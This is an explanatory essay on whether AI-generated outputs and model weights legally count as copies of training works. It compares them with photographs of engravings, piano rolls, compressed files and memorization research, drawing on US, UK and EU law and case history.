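# Is an image, text or song generated by a trained model a copy? The comparisons with photographs, stored files and playback

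## What copyright forbids and how a trained model produces a copy

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, pictures or sound. Engineers train them on very large collections of existing works, many of them under copyright. Copyright lets the owner of a creative work control who may copy it and who may use it in certain other ways. Most of what a model produces matches no single work in the collection, but occasionally an output matches one almost exactly. A court may then have to decide whether that output is legally a copy, and whether the model is one too. More than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

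Suppose a user types a caption into an image generator and gets a picture that matches, pixel for pixel, a photograph that the photographer never licensed. An engineer who searches the model will find no JPEG or other image file, only a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model outputs. The list is far too short to hold the training pictures in any ordinary way. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, said in 2022 that it had squeezed two billion images, totaling a hundred terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is at most two bytes per image, and a single uncompressed color pixel takes three.

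This picture raises several legal questions. Did anyone copy the photograph? A person who arrives independently at the same image infringes nothing. Does the new picture take enough of the old one? Is the work fixed in a saved file, the model's weights or some other object? Who made the copy, given that the user typed the caption, one company trained the model and another may run the service? Which of the owner's exclusive rights does the act involve? Does a defense excuse it?

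### The acts that copyright reserves to the owner

Under U.S. law (*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*), only the copyright owner may reproduce a work "in copies or phonorecords", prepare derivative works based on it (such as a translation or film version), distribute copies to the public, and perform or display the work publicly. Public performance, meaning playing or showing a work to the public, needs a license even when nobody makes a copy.

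Under section 101 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a copy is a physical object that holds a work in fixed form, so that a person can perceive or reproduce the work from it, directly or with the help of a machine. Any method of fixing the work will do, including one that nobody had invented when Congress passed the act. Phonorecords are the equivalent objects for sound. A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". A reel of film meets that test, but the image it projects on a cinema screen does not. Because the definition allows for a machine, a model could be a copy of a photograph even if it contains no JPEG. The weights are stored on a disk like any other file, but it is harder to determine whether they contain the photograph.

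Read literally, the definitions in American copyright law are circular, and an unauthorized copy could never exist. The reproduction right covers only copies and phonorecords, copies are objects in which a work is fixed, and a work counts as fixed only when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Lemley and Cooper point this out and add that courts have consistently ignored the problem or perhaps never noticed it. They conclude that the wording alone does not settle whether a model's weights are a copy, and that judges may have to turn to logic, policy and the purpose of the law.

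European Union law is worded more broadly. Article 2 of *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), usually known as the InfoSoc Directive, requires member states to give authors control over the reproduction of all or part of a work "by any means and in any form". The right covers indirect copies as well as direct ones, and temporary copies as well as lasting ones. Even a copy that lasts a fraction of a second counts. Because computers constantly make such copies, Article 5(1) exempts a temporary copy, but only if it is transient or incidental, is an essential part of a technological process whose sole purpose is a network transmission or a lawful use, and has no economic significance of its own. Article 3 adds a right of communication to the public, which includes making a work available for people to access when and where they choose, as on a website.

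In the United Kingdom, section 16 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lists the acts that copyright restricts, which are copying, issuing copies to the public, renting and lending, performing in public, communicating to the public and adapting. Section 17 defines the copying of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as "reproducing the work in any material form", which includes storing it in any medium by electronic means. Transient copies also count.

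A copy need not be complete or perfect in any of these systems. A US federal appeals court held in 1947 that infringement is not "confined to literal and exact repetition", and American courts now ask whether the two works are substantially similar. Section 16 of the British act extends to "any substantial part" of a work. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq v DDF* (2009) that copyright protects the parts of a work because they "share the originality of the whole work". The photograph in the example easily meets all of these tests, but four lines from a song would be a harder case.

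Defenses vary more from place to place. American courts can excuse unlicensed copying as fair use after weighing four statutory factors. European courts apply a list of exceptions, including one for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyze them automatically unless the owner has reserved that right.

### Training set, weights, output

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the process that leads from a photographer's work to the image on a user's screen into eight stages: the creative works themselves, their conversion into data, the assembly of training datasets, the training of a model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), deployment in a service, generation, and alignment, in which developers adjust the model and the service to people's needs. Different companies may control different stages, which is one reason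 there is no standard answer to the question of who made the copy. The copy itself can be in only a few places, and the ones that matter here are the training set, the weights and the output.

Copying is easy to establish for the training set, because a company cannot train on a photograph without a file of it. Defendants in the American suits concede that they made such copies and plead fair use. Copying is also fairly easy to assess in the output, since a judge can compare two pictures side by side.

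Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a photograph affects who is liable and for how much. If they do, the company that trained the model made that copy, and unless a defense applies it has infringed even if no user ever asks for the photograph. Everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper point out the odd result that a firm that publishes its weights would probably face larger damages than one that keeps the same sort of model on its own servers. Copyright owners can also ask a court to order a model destroyed, as the *New York Times* did in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. If the weights hold only information from which a computer can assemble the photograph on request, the output may still infringe but the model probably does not, and the dispute is then over who caused the output.

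American plaintiffs first argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training set, regardless of what it can output. Judges have generally rejected that argument, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, called a version of it "nonsensical". When Lemley and Cooper wrote, no American court had decided the narrower question of whether a model contains a copy of one particular work, but European courts had. In November 2025 a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in the model behind ChatGPT, and an English court found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in that case. The two courts considered different models and different evidence, and applied different law.

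### How a model gets from a prompt to an output

A text model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The dog barked at the", the token "cat" may receive a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". Software then selects one token according to some rule, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the passage is complete.

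The rule for selecting tokens, called the decoding procedure, is separate from the model. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. More commonly, the software samples, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" can be followed by "Potter" in one run and "Truman" in another.

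The probability that sampling yields a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that a model generates a given passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. When the passage comes from the training data, researchers call this its extraction probability. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 90 percent, the chance of getting all fifty is about half a percent, but at 99.9 percent per token it is about 95 percent. A model that samples will therefore reproduce a long passage reliably only if it gives almost all the probability to the right token at every step, and the rules of English never narrow the choice that far for fifty tokens in a row.

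Most well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, grew out of a different technique, diffusion, which works on the whole picture at once. During training, the software starts with a photograph, adds a known amount of random noise, and has the model estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The software then compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next estimate closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times, with different pictures and amounts of noise.

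To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. The model estimates, based on the user's caption, what noise must be removed to leave a plausible picture. The software removes some of it, and the model estimates again. After a few dozen rounds a picture is left, and the software has not opened a stored photograph at any point. Stable Diffusion runs these rounds on a compressed numerical version of the picture, which a separate component expands into pixels at the end.

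A training photograph survives in the model only through its influence on the estimates. For most photographs that influence is tiny, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" leads from different starting noise to different dogs. The influence can be much larger if the same photograph appeared many times in the training set, always with the same caption. Each round of noise removal under that caption may then push toward that photograph, and the process can arrive at it from almost any starting point. This is roughly how a model whose file averages two bytes per training picture can produce a pixel-for-pixel match, since it uses far more than that average on a few pictures and far less on the rest.

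Text and image models both have a fixed part and a random part. The weights stay the same between requests and change only with further training. The randomness comes from outside the weights, in the drawing of tokens or the starting noise, and a user who sets the random seed (the number from which a computer derives its random choices) can usually get the same result twice. An AI company therefore cannot argue very convincingly that nothing is fixed in the model merely because its answers vary. The owner of the photograph has an equal difficulty, because fixed weights do not show that the photograph is in them.

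### Memorization and extraction

Researchers say that a model has memorized a training item when its weights encode that item closely enough for the model to produce it exactly or nearly so. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, offers lawyers a stricter definition. A model has memorized a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This definition excludes general knowledge of what dogs look like, as well as stock phrases that the model could have learned from many sources.

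Extraction means deliberately prompting a model to output an item it memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "regurgitation" for cases where a model outputs a memorized item whether or not the user wanted it. In both cases, the model memorized the item during training, and the output only reveals this. A successful extraction therefore shows that the model memorized the item, provided the researchers have ruled out chance and did not include the text in the prompt. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorize it, because a better prompt might have worked or a filter in the company's service might have blocked the output. Estimates of how much of their training data language models memorize range from 0.1 to 10 percent and depend heavily on the model and the method.

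Some people dispute that the weights are the right place to look for a copy. The *New York Times* showed in its complaint of December 2023 that GPT-4, given the opening of a *Times* article, would continue it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called this "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point by joking that the *Times* should sue the toothpick company, because a toothpick measured precisely enough contains the day's lead article once its length is converted into binary and then into English.

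The joke fails on a question of bookkeeping: where does the information come from?

Someone who measures a toothpick in a unit chosen so that its length encodes an article has supplied the whole article through that choice. Similarly, as Lemley and Cooper observe, Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types it. When a model reproduces a photograph from a ten-word caption, however, or the next several hundred words of an article from its opening, whatever the prompt leaves out has to come from the weights.

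Locating the information does not settle whether the law should call it a copy, and even allies disagree about that. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in the sense of copyright law. The US Copyright Office reasoned similarly in 2025 that weights are fixed in a tangible medium and so is anything they contain. Two years after the essay with Grimmelmann, Cooper and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, took a narrower and openly tentative view. They expect courts to find a copy in the weights only where the work is straightforward to extract. On their reading, a work that emerges once in a thousand varied attempts is memorized in the technical sense but probably not fixed in the legal sense. Lemley has represented defendants in suits over Stability AI's, Meta's and Anthropic's models, but the argument rests on the statute's requirement of stability,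 and readers can check it against the text.

Because the statutes leave so much open, much of the argument relies on comparisons with older technologies. A photograph of an engraving reproduces the picture by a completely different process from the engraver's, which bears on whether the method of copying matters. A piano roll, a JPEG or an MP3 holds a work in a form that only a machine can turn back into music or a picture, and JPEGs and MP3s discard some of the detail. A video game computes its pictures afresh for each player, much as an image model does for each caption. A hotel that plays the radio to its guests brings them a song without making a new recording, so a copyright owner may have a claim even where nobody can identify a copy.

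## Photographs of engravings: copying by a new process

In Victorian Britain, a household that wanted a famous painting on the wall usually bought an engraving of it. An engraver spent months cutting the picture into a metal plate, and the print seller paid the painter for permission. William Holman Hunt received £200 for *The Light of the World*, which William Henry Simmons engraved and the print seller Ernest Gambart published in 1860. Photographers then began to photograph such prints and sell the photographs, which were smaller and far cheaper. Gambart sued over Hunt's picture and Rosa Bonheur's *The Horse Fair*, and won *Gambart v Ball* in 1863.

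The defense in that case argued that the photographs were not copies because they appealed to people who could never have afforded the engraving. The judges thought this irrelevant, according to the legal historian Elena Cooper in *Copyright History and The Light of the World by William Holman Hunt*. A small photograph infringed because it "conveys the pleasure to the mind" of the original. Chief Justice Erle also concluded that photographing a print was a manner of copying it, and the three other judges agreed.

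In *Rossiter et al. v. Hall* (1866), the owners of a copyrighted engraving, *The Home of Washington*, sued Joseph Hall in the federal Circuit Court for eastern New York for selling photographs of it. Hall argued that the 1831 copyright act reserved "printing" and "reprinting" to the owner, and that photography was neither. He also argued that Congress could not have meant to forbid photography, because nobody had discovered it by 1831.

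Judge Benedict rejected both points. Congress had forbidden people to "engrave, etch or work, sell or copy" a protected print, and he read "copy" as a general word added to cover methods the specific words left out. If it covered anything, it should cover the method that "more nearly than any other, produces a perfect copy". He also reasoned that if Hall were right, people could photograph whole books and authors would have no remedy. Congress had extended the act to photographs in 1865 without adding photography to the list of forbidden acts, so on Hall's reading the act did not stop people from copying photographs by photographing them, which was the method anybody would use.

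Under these cases, a new process does not stop the result from being a copy. The argument that an image generator cannot make copies because it never opens a stored photograph is a version of Hall's. The rule was fairly new at the time. According to *The Scope of Artistic Copyright in Nineteenth-Century England* (Stern, 2021), British copyright in 1800 barely reached beyond direct and complete reproduction, although some statutes had broader wording. Parliament removed much of the doubt for paintings, drawings and photographs in the *Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862*, which reserved copying "by any Means and of any Size" to the author. The modern American definition of copies similarly covers methods "now known or later developed".

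The mechanical nature of photography came up again in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), this time as a reason to deny photographers any copyright. A lithographic company had printed 85,000 copies of a portrait of Oscar Wilde by the photographer Napoleon Sarony. The company did not dispute that its lithographs were copies, but it argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that a photograph merely reproduces what stands before the lens and has no author. The justices left open whether that was true of ordinary photographs. They held that Sarony's portrait was an original work because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression.

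So a machine can make a copy, but it has to copy the part that a person created. A judge comparing a generated picture with a photograph should therefore look for that part. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The photographer did not create the shape of her face or her hairstyle, so a generated picture that shares only those features takes nothing the photographer owns. A generated picture that matches the whole portrait also takes the photographer's framing, lighting and choice of moment.

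### The pixels of an ordinary photograph are estimates too

A model computes every pixel of a generated picture, but this does not fully distinguish it from a digital photograph, which is also partly computed. A digital camera's sensor has millions of sites that collect light during the exposure, and the camera turns the amount at each site into a number. The sites measure only the amount of light, not its color, so in most cameras each one sits under a red, green or blue filter. A site under a red filter measures only red light, and software estimates its green and blue values from the neighboring sites.

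A 24-megapixel camera takes 24 million measurements and produces 72 million color values, of which 48 million are estimates. The software then adjusts the color balance, suppresses noise and sharpens edges, which changes the measured values as well. Saving the picture as a JPEG discards some fine detail, and the finished file contains hardly any of the values the sensor measured.

Anyone would call a phone picture of Simmons's engraving a copy, even though the phone computes the pixels, so computing pixels cannot be what separates a generator from a camera. They differ in where the information for their estimates comes from. All of the camera's information about the print comes from light that left the print a fraction of a second earlier. If someone slides the print away, the camera photographs the table. A person also chose to point the camera at the print.

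A photographer points a camera at a particular engraving. Engineers adjust a generator's weights using an entire training set, and the user supplies only a caption. Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build models typically do not know exactly what a model retains or where. A judge cannot trace a photograph through the weights the way one can trace light from an engraving to a negative.

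No single training photograph contributes much to most outputs, so *Gambart v Ball* gives none of the photographers a claim over them. The comparison with a photographed engraving is much closer for a memorized photograph, because the model's estimates lead back to that one picture. Even then, the nineteenth-century cases answer only the objection that the process is new. Nobody in those cases doubted that the photographer had started from the engraving, but the owner of a training photograph has to show that the generator's output came from it.

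Lemley and Cooper warn that metaphors from familiar technology can distort as well as clarify, and Lee and colleagues urge courts to beware of metaphors that make hard problems look easy, though none of them singles out cameras. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that regurgitating a work is copying in the sense relevant to copyright law, which is why plaintiffs put such outputs in their complaints. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) reports that courts and commentators largely agree that an output substantially similar to a training work can be a copy. The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* had trouble because they did not produce enough evidence of such outputs.

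### Making the same picture again from memory

A photographer who restages a picture is a closer comparison for a generator than one who photographs it directly. In 1859 James Robinson, a Dublin photographer, saw Henry Wallis's painting of the dead poet Thomas Chatterton in a gallery and decided to sell it as a stereoscopic view, a pair of photographs that looks three-dimensional through a viewer. This required a scene with real depth, so he could not simply photograph the flat canvas. Robinson had a scene painter make a backdrop, arranged furniture as he remembered it from the painting, and had his assistant pose as the corpse. The publisher Robert Turner, who had bought the right to engrave the painting, sued Robinson, who insisted that his picture was "no copy".

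Turner won, but Slauter (2021), in *The 'Death of Chatterton' Case*, explains that the appeal court relied on breach of confidence. No British statute protected paintings yet, and Robinson had abused his admission to the gallery. The case is therefore weak authority on what counts as a copy, but it is an early example of the defense that a picture is original because its maker built it from scratch. Robinson's account of his memory did not satisfy the court, and he may have worked partly from a wood engraving in a magazine.

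The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided the point under copyright law in *Gross v. Seligman* (1914). A photographer had posed a young woman for a picture called *Grace of Youth*, and the copyright had passed to others. Two years later he photographed her again in much the same pose. The background was different, she was smiling, and she had aged slightly. The judges thought he had been "careful to introduce only enough differences to argue about". They found that he had used the first picture to produce the second. It seemed immaterial to them whether he had a print in front of him while he arranged the pose or only a vivid memory of it.

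The photographer could make the second photograph from memory, without using light from the first or having its negative or a print in the room. This is a better match for a model that has memorized a photograph, since its weights also preserve the picture in a form nobody can look at. The match is imperfect because the judges relied partly on the same artist having made both pictures, and they evidently thought he was trying to duplicate the first. A company that trains a model on two billion images may have no such aim and may have taken steps to prevent duplication.

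Under the same opinion, however, any other artist could photograph the same woman. Even if the result happened to look almost exactly like *Grace of Youth*, it would be "in no true sense a copy", and the owner of the first picture would have to accept it.

English judges have drawn a similar line, and the similarity between the pictures does not by itself explain their decisions. In 1997 the band Oasis tried to stop *The Sun* from selling a poster of an elaborate scene the band had set up for an album cover, with a white Rolls-Royce in a swimming pool. The newspaper's photographer had shot the set itself, from the same angle and at about the same time as the band's photographer. *Copyright in Photographs* (2012) recounts that the judge saw no arguable infringement of the band's photograph, because the newspaper's photographer had reproduced no part of its print or negative. In 2012, by contrast,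 a court found that a tea company's picture of a red bus on a gray Westminster Bridge infringed a similar souvenir photograph, even though the two differed in composition. *A black and white photograph of a red bus* (Borghi, 2012) reports that the shared elements amounted to a substantial part of the earlier work.

### Keats's ode and George Harrison

The best-known statement of the principle comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936). Hand wrote that if a man who had never known Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* composed it anew "by some magic," he would be its author and could copyright it. Others could not copy his poem, though they could copy Keats's. Because the two poems are word for word the same, whether a third copy infringed would depend on which poem the copyist had used, and nobody could tell that from the copy itself.

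Hand needed the principle because MGM denied using the plaintiffs' play, *Dishonored Lady*, to make its film *Letty Lynton*. The studio had negotiated for the play but failed to get it past the industry's censor. It then bought a novel based on the same real murder case, the 1857 trial of Madeleine Smith, a young Glasgow woman accused of poisoning her lover. Hand said a shared source makes a denial more believable. But the film matched the play in details that neither the trial nor the novel contained. In both the play and the film, the villain sings the same Gaucho song and dies of strychnine instead of arsenic, and a man saves the heroine from a district attorney by saying she spent the night with him. A crop, a scratch on the negative or a photographer's watermark can likewise reveal the source of a picture.

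Hand held that MGM could be liable even if its writers had honestly forgotten what they took, because "unconscious plagiarism is actionable quite as much as deliberate". Forty years later George Harrison lost *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976) on the same principle. His song *My Sweet Lord* repeats one short phrase four times and then another three times, with a small ornamental note in the second repetition. *He's So Fine*, a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, has the same phrases in the same order, with the same ornament in the same place, but repeats the second phrase four times. Neither phrase was unusual, but even Harrison's own expert had never come across the sequence elsewhere.

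Judge Owen believed that Harrison had not copied on purpose, and concluded that he chose the combination because "his subconscious knew it already had worked". Owen still found infringement, because Harrison had known the earlier song, which topped the American charts for five weeks, and the two songs were virtually identical. A company that says it never meant its image generator to reproduce anything can expect a court to reject that defence too.

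Buccafusco (2023) argues in *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation* that the doctrine of independent creation rests on ideas about memory that psychologists have discarded. Harrison's case shows the difficulty, because the judge had to infer a mental process that Harrison himself could not report. A model's history is easier to check in one respect, because a developer that has kept the training data can search them.

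### When the original was in the training data, and when it was not

When a user types a caption and gets a pixel-for-pixel match of a photograph in the training data, it is no defense under *Rossiter* that the process was new, under *Gross* that no one had the photograph at hand, or under *Bright Tunes* that no one intended the match. But Harrison had heard the song, and the user may never have seen the photograph. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) answers that such a defendant did have access to the work, through the model, and that a striking enough similarity may make access irrelevant anyway.

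A work's presence in the training data does not prove that it caused an output. A plain red circle may match a training image simply because the user asked for a red circle. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a test for cause, under which an output infringes if the model could not produce it without the work in its training data. Under this test, a firm that never trained on a photograph can still be responsible if it builds on another company's model that did. If a model trained without the photograph produces much the same picture, that suggests the photograph was not essential.

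This test provides useful evidence of copying, though training a large model a second time to run it would be expensive. It is less suitable as a definition of copying, because American law gives no defense to someone who would have copied the work from another source anyway. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* accepts this point as an objection to a related technical standard. Suppose the training data include both the photograph and a pirated poster of it. If only one is removed, the model can still output the picture because of the other, so the test works here only if "the work" means every version of it.

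If no version of the photograph was in the training data, Hand's example of the ode applies, and even a pixel-identical output does not infringe. But his example supposed magic. Chance might produce the same red circle, but not the same crowd on the same street, down to the last pixel. A court shown such a match would have good reason to suspect that the records were incomplete or that the picture had come in by another route. The user may have uploaded it as a starting image, or the training set may have held a cropped version under another name or a snapshot of the photograph hanging in a gallery. Victorian print sellers already argued that a photograph of an engraving indirectly copied the painting behind it, and EU law now expressly extends the reproduction right to indirect copies.

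## Piano rolls, JPEGs and MP3s: copies that only a machine can read

Nobody can see a photograph by looking at a model's weights. In 1908 that might have been a complete defense in an American court, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision that year in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, a suit over player pianos.

A player piano plays music from a roll of paper with holes in it. As the roll passes over a row of air ducts, each hole lets air into a duct, working a mechanism that sounds a note. Americans had at least 70,000 of these instruments in 1902, and manufacturers made more than a million rolls that year. The Apollo Company sold both players and rolls, including rolls of two songs by Adam Geibel, *Little Cotton Dolly* and *Kentucky Babe*. White-Smith, which owned the copyrights, sued.

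An arranger could make a roll by working through the printed score and marking on paper where the hole for each note should go, so the roll held the notes of the song in order. In a similar English case in 1900, the judge Lord Lindley conceded that the defendants had, in a sense, copied their rolls from the sheet music, but he still ruled in their favor.

Apollo won in the Supreme Court too, where Justice Day held for the court that a tune could be copied only by writing or printing it "in intelligible notation". Most of the evidence was that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as a musician reads a score, so Day regarded the rolls as parts of a machine. He also pointed out that White-Smith's reading of the statute would make music box cylinders and phonograph records infringements. Congress had known about such devices and earlier rulings in their favor, and had amended the statute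 several times without mentioning them.

Justice Holmes disliked the result but accepted it because of those earlier rulings. He thought copyright in a tune protects a particular arrangement of sounds, and anything that mechanically reproduces that arrangement should count as a copy. He wrote that Congress ought to change the statute if it was too narrow for that.

Congress did so a year later in *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909), which gave composers control over "any form of record" from which someone could read or reproduce their music. Once a composer had let one company make rolls of a song, though, any other company could make them too, for two cents a roll. The new right covered only songs published and copyrighted after the act, and the act did not change the meaning of "copy."

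The wording that displaced *White-Smith* dates from the early 1960s. A preliminary draft of a new copyright law covered any recording from which people could perceive the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The discussions of 1961 to 1964 largely ignored computers, according to the *Summary of the Legislative History of Computer-Related Issues and the Photocopy Issue*, but Congress kept the phrase in the 1976 act. The U.S. House committee report, *H.R. Rep. No. 94-1476* (1976), explains that the broad language was meant to avoid the "artificial and largely unjustifiable distinctions" that came from *White-Smith*. Under the new wording, a work could be in words, numbers or sounds, and the object holding it could be printed, punched or magnetic.

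A company can therefore no longer defend its model on the ground that nobody can read the weights.

### Programs in chips

In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983), the Third Circuit applied the new wording to computer programs. Franklin sold the ACE 100, a computer designed to run software written for the Apple II, and had copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs. Franklin admitted the copying, which would have been hard to deny because one of the programs on its disk still contained the name of James Huston, the Apple programmer who had embedded it there.

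Franklin argued instead that copyright did not protect the programs at all. Programmers usually write source code, which people can read. Another program then translates it into object code, the zeros and ones that operate the processor. Apple distributed its programs as object code, on disks and in memory chips. The trial judge had wondered whether copyright covered only works designed for a human reader, or also works that took an expert "with a microscope and patience" to read them. The appeals court saw no basis for the doubt, because Congress had intended to eliminate the distinctions drawn from *White-Smith*.

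The same court had rejected a version of the argument in 1982, in *Williams v. Artic*, a case about a video game. The judges refused to create an "unlimited loophole" that would let a rival duplicate the chip holding a program even though it could not copy the program's text (passage reproduced by Digital Law Online). Nussbaum (1984), in *Software Protection*, thought *Franklin* had helped to stabilize the law by extending protection to all programs, including those in chips.

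*Franklin* decided whether object code could have a copyright, while a dispute over a model is about whether the model infringes a copyright. The statute uses the same definition of fixation for both questions, and Lemley and Cooper presume that the standard is the same. They also note that object code follows predictably from source code, since the same compiler turns the same source into the same result. Apple's chips held its programs exactly, whereas picture and music files often lose some of the original.

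### Files that leave something out

A photograph 768 pixels wide and 512 high, a common size for test pictures in compression research, has 393,216 pixels. Each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so the uncompressed picture is about 1,180 kilobytes.

Lossless compression makes a file shorter without discarding anything. Software can replace two hundred identical white pixels with an instruction to draw two hundred white pixels, and later rebuild the row exactly. PNG, a lossless picture format, typically reduces a photograph of this size to 600 or 700 kilobytes. It cannot go much lower because photographs contain a lot of fine grain that follows no pattern.

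JPEG goes much further by discarding what people are unlikely to miss. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software separates brightness from color and keeps only one color measurement for every four pixels, because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. This halves the data to 590 kilobytes.
2. It cuts the picture into blocks of eight by eight values and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat tone through broad stripes to a fine checkerboard. The 64 values become 64 strengths, one for each pattern, and almost nothing is lost.
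3. It divides each strength by a preset number and rounds the result. A strength of 70 divided by 16 rounds to 4, which becomes 64 when someone opens the picture. The divisor for a fine pattern may be 99, so a strength of 35 rounds to zero and the pattern disappears from that block.
4. It writes the remaining numbers, most of which are now zeros, in a compact code that loses nothing more.

The finished file might take up 60 kilobytes, about a twentieth of the original size, and few people would notice the difference at normal viewing size. No byte in it gives the color of a particular pixel, so to show the picture a computer multiplies the stored numbers back up and adds the patterns together. The patterns are the same for every JPEG, and the file holds only what is particular to this photograph. Similarly, a piano roll determines which notes sound and when, while the piano supplies the tone.

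MP3 treats sound in much the same way. The software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, breaks each slice into frequencies, and uses few or no bits for sounds that louder ones would keep a listener from hearing. A four-minute song takes up about 42 megabytes on a CD and less than 4 as an MP3 of ordinary quality. The Council of Europe's *MP3* describes the result as near-CD quality.

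In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000), a court considered whether the detail missing from an MP3 matters to copyright. MP3.com had bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers, so that subscribers who already owned a CD could listen to it over the internet. In a footnote to its brief, the company suggested that its files were not reproductions, because their sounds were not physically identical to those on the CDs. But it conceded that the human ear could not tell them apart, and that it wanted its files to sound as close to the CD as possible. Judge Rakoff held that a "slight, humanly undetectable difference" did not take a file outside the Copyright Act.

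MP3.com was an easy case. If listeners can hear what is missing, a court has to decide whether enough of the song remains, as it does with any imperfect copy. A developer that tries to stop its model from memorizing songs would not make MP3.com's second concession either, although infringement does not require intent.

In 2018 the Second Circuit considered whether a digital file can be moved without being copied. ReDigi ran a marketplace for second-hand digital music, and its software deleted each piece of a file from the seller's computer as soon as the piece reached ReDigi's server. The company argued that it had not reproduced the file, since the song was never in both places. According to Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, Judge Leval rejected this because the material object that held the song on the server was different from the one on the seller's computer. The court held in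 *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc.* that a resale involved at least one unauthorized reproduction, according to the summary at Stanford Copyright and Fair Use. By this reasoning, if a model's weights contain a photograph, sending the weights to another company makes a new copy even if the sender deletes its own.

### One photograph stored as a neural network

A neural network can store a photograph, as a JPEG does. *COIN* (2021), by Dupont, Goliński, Alizadeh and colleagues, trains a small network on a single photograph. The network takes a pixel's position as two numbers and returns the pixel's color. The software adjusts the weights until these colors closely match the real ones, then rounds the weights and saves them as the image file. To open the file, a computer runs the network once for each pixel.

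For the photograph of 768 by 512 pixels, a network with about 7,500 weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 15 kilobytes. At file sizes this small, COIN's pictures were closer to the originals than JPEGs were, but JPEG did better at larger sizes. Later systems have largely closed the gap with conventional formats. *C3* (Kim, Bauer, Theis and colleagues, 2023) fitted a small network and a set of accompanying numbers to each picture, and on a standard collection of photographs it matched the reference software for H.266, one of the most efficient conventional formats.

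It is hard to see how a court could treat such weights differently from a JPEG. The weights are numbers set by training, they store no pixels, and the computer calculates the whole picture afresh each time. People make the same points about large models, but here they don't prevent the weights from being a copy of the photograph.

The case of a single photograph is easy. Suppose an engineer trains the same 7,500 weights on two photographs, with an extra input to choose between them, and then on a thousand. That leaves an average of 15 bytes per photograph, and Stable Diffusion has far less than that for each of its training images. Most of the thousand would come out as smears of color, if the network could produce them at all. The weights start as a copy of the first photograph and end as a copy of almost none of them, with no obvious place to draw a line. The network might also reproduce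 three of the thousand very well and the rest not at all, which the average would not show.

### Is a large model a compressed version of its training data?

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, argue that a model's weights can be treated as a compressed representation of its training set, because training reduces the error the model makes when it reconstructs that set. They conclude that the weights could be a reproduction or, more likely, a derivative work.

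Calling a model a derivative work does not remove the need to examine individual works, at least in the United States. Lemley and Cooper explain that American courts require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original's protected expression, which is also the test for a copy. Anyone arguing that a model is a derivative work of a photograph therefore still has to find that photograph in the model.

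A precise mathematical result lies behind the talk of compression, and people often take it to prove more than it does. Delétang, Ruoss, Duquenne and colleagues set it out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024). Suppose the sender and the receiver of a text both have the same language model. The sender can then use a short code for a token that the model expected and a longer one for a surprise. With an efficient code, the cost of a token to which the model gives probability p is

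bits = log₂(1/p)

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 99.9 percent takes about a seven-hundredth of a bit. The receiver can rebuild the text exactly, so the compression is lossless. A model that predicts the text better compresses it more.

The researchers used Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained on text, to compress pieces of photographs to about 43 percent of their original size, against about 59 percent for PNG. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is needed both to compress and to decompress the images. Chinchilla did not contain the photographs, but it had learned a general skill at predicting sequences, which was enough to compress a kind of data it had hardly seen. A model's ability to compress a work therefore does not prove that the work is in its weights. Lemley and Cooper make the same distinction. The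 result concerns the kind of data a model predicts well on average, and does not mean that every training item can be retrieved.

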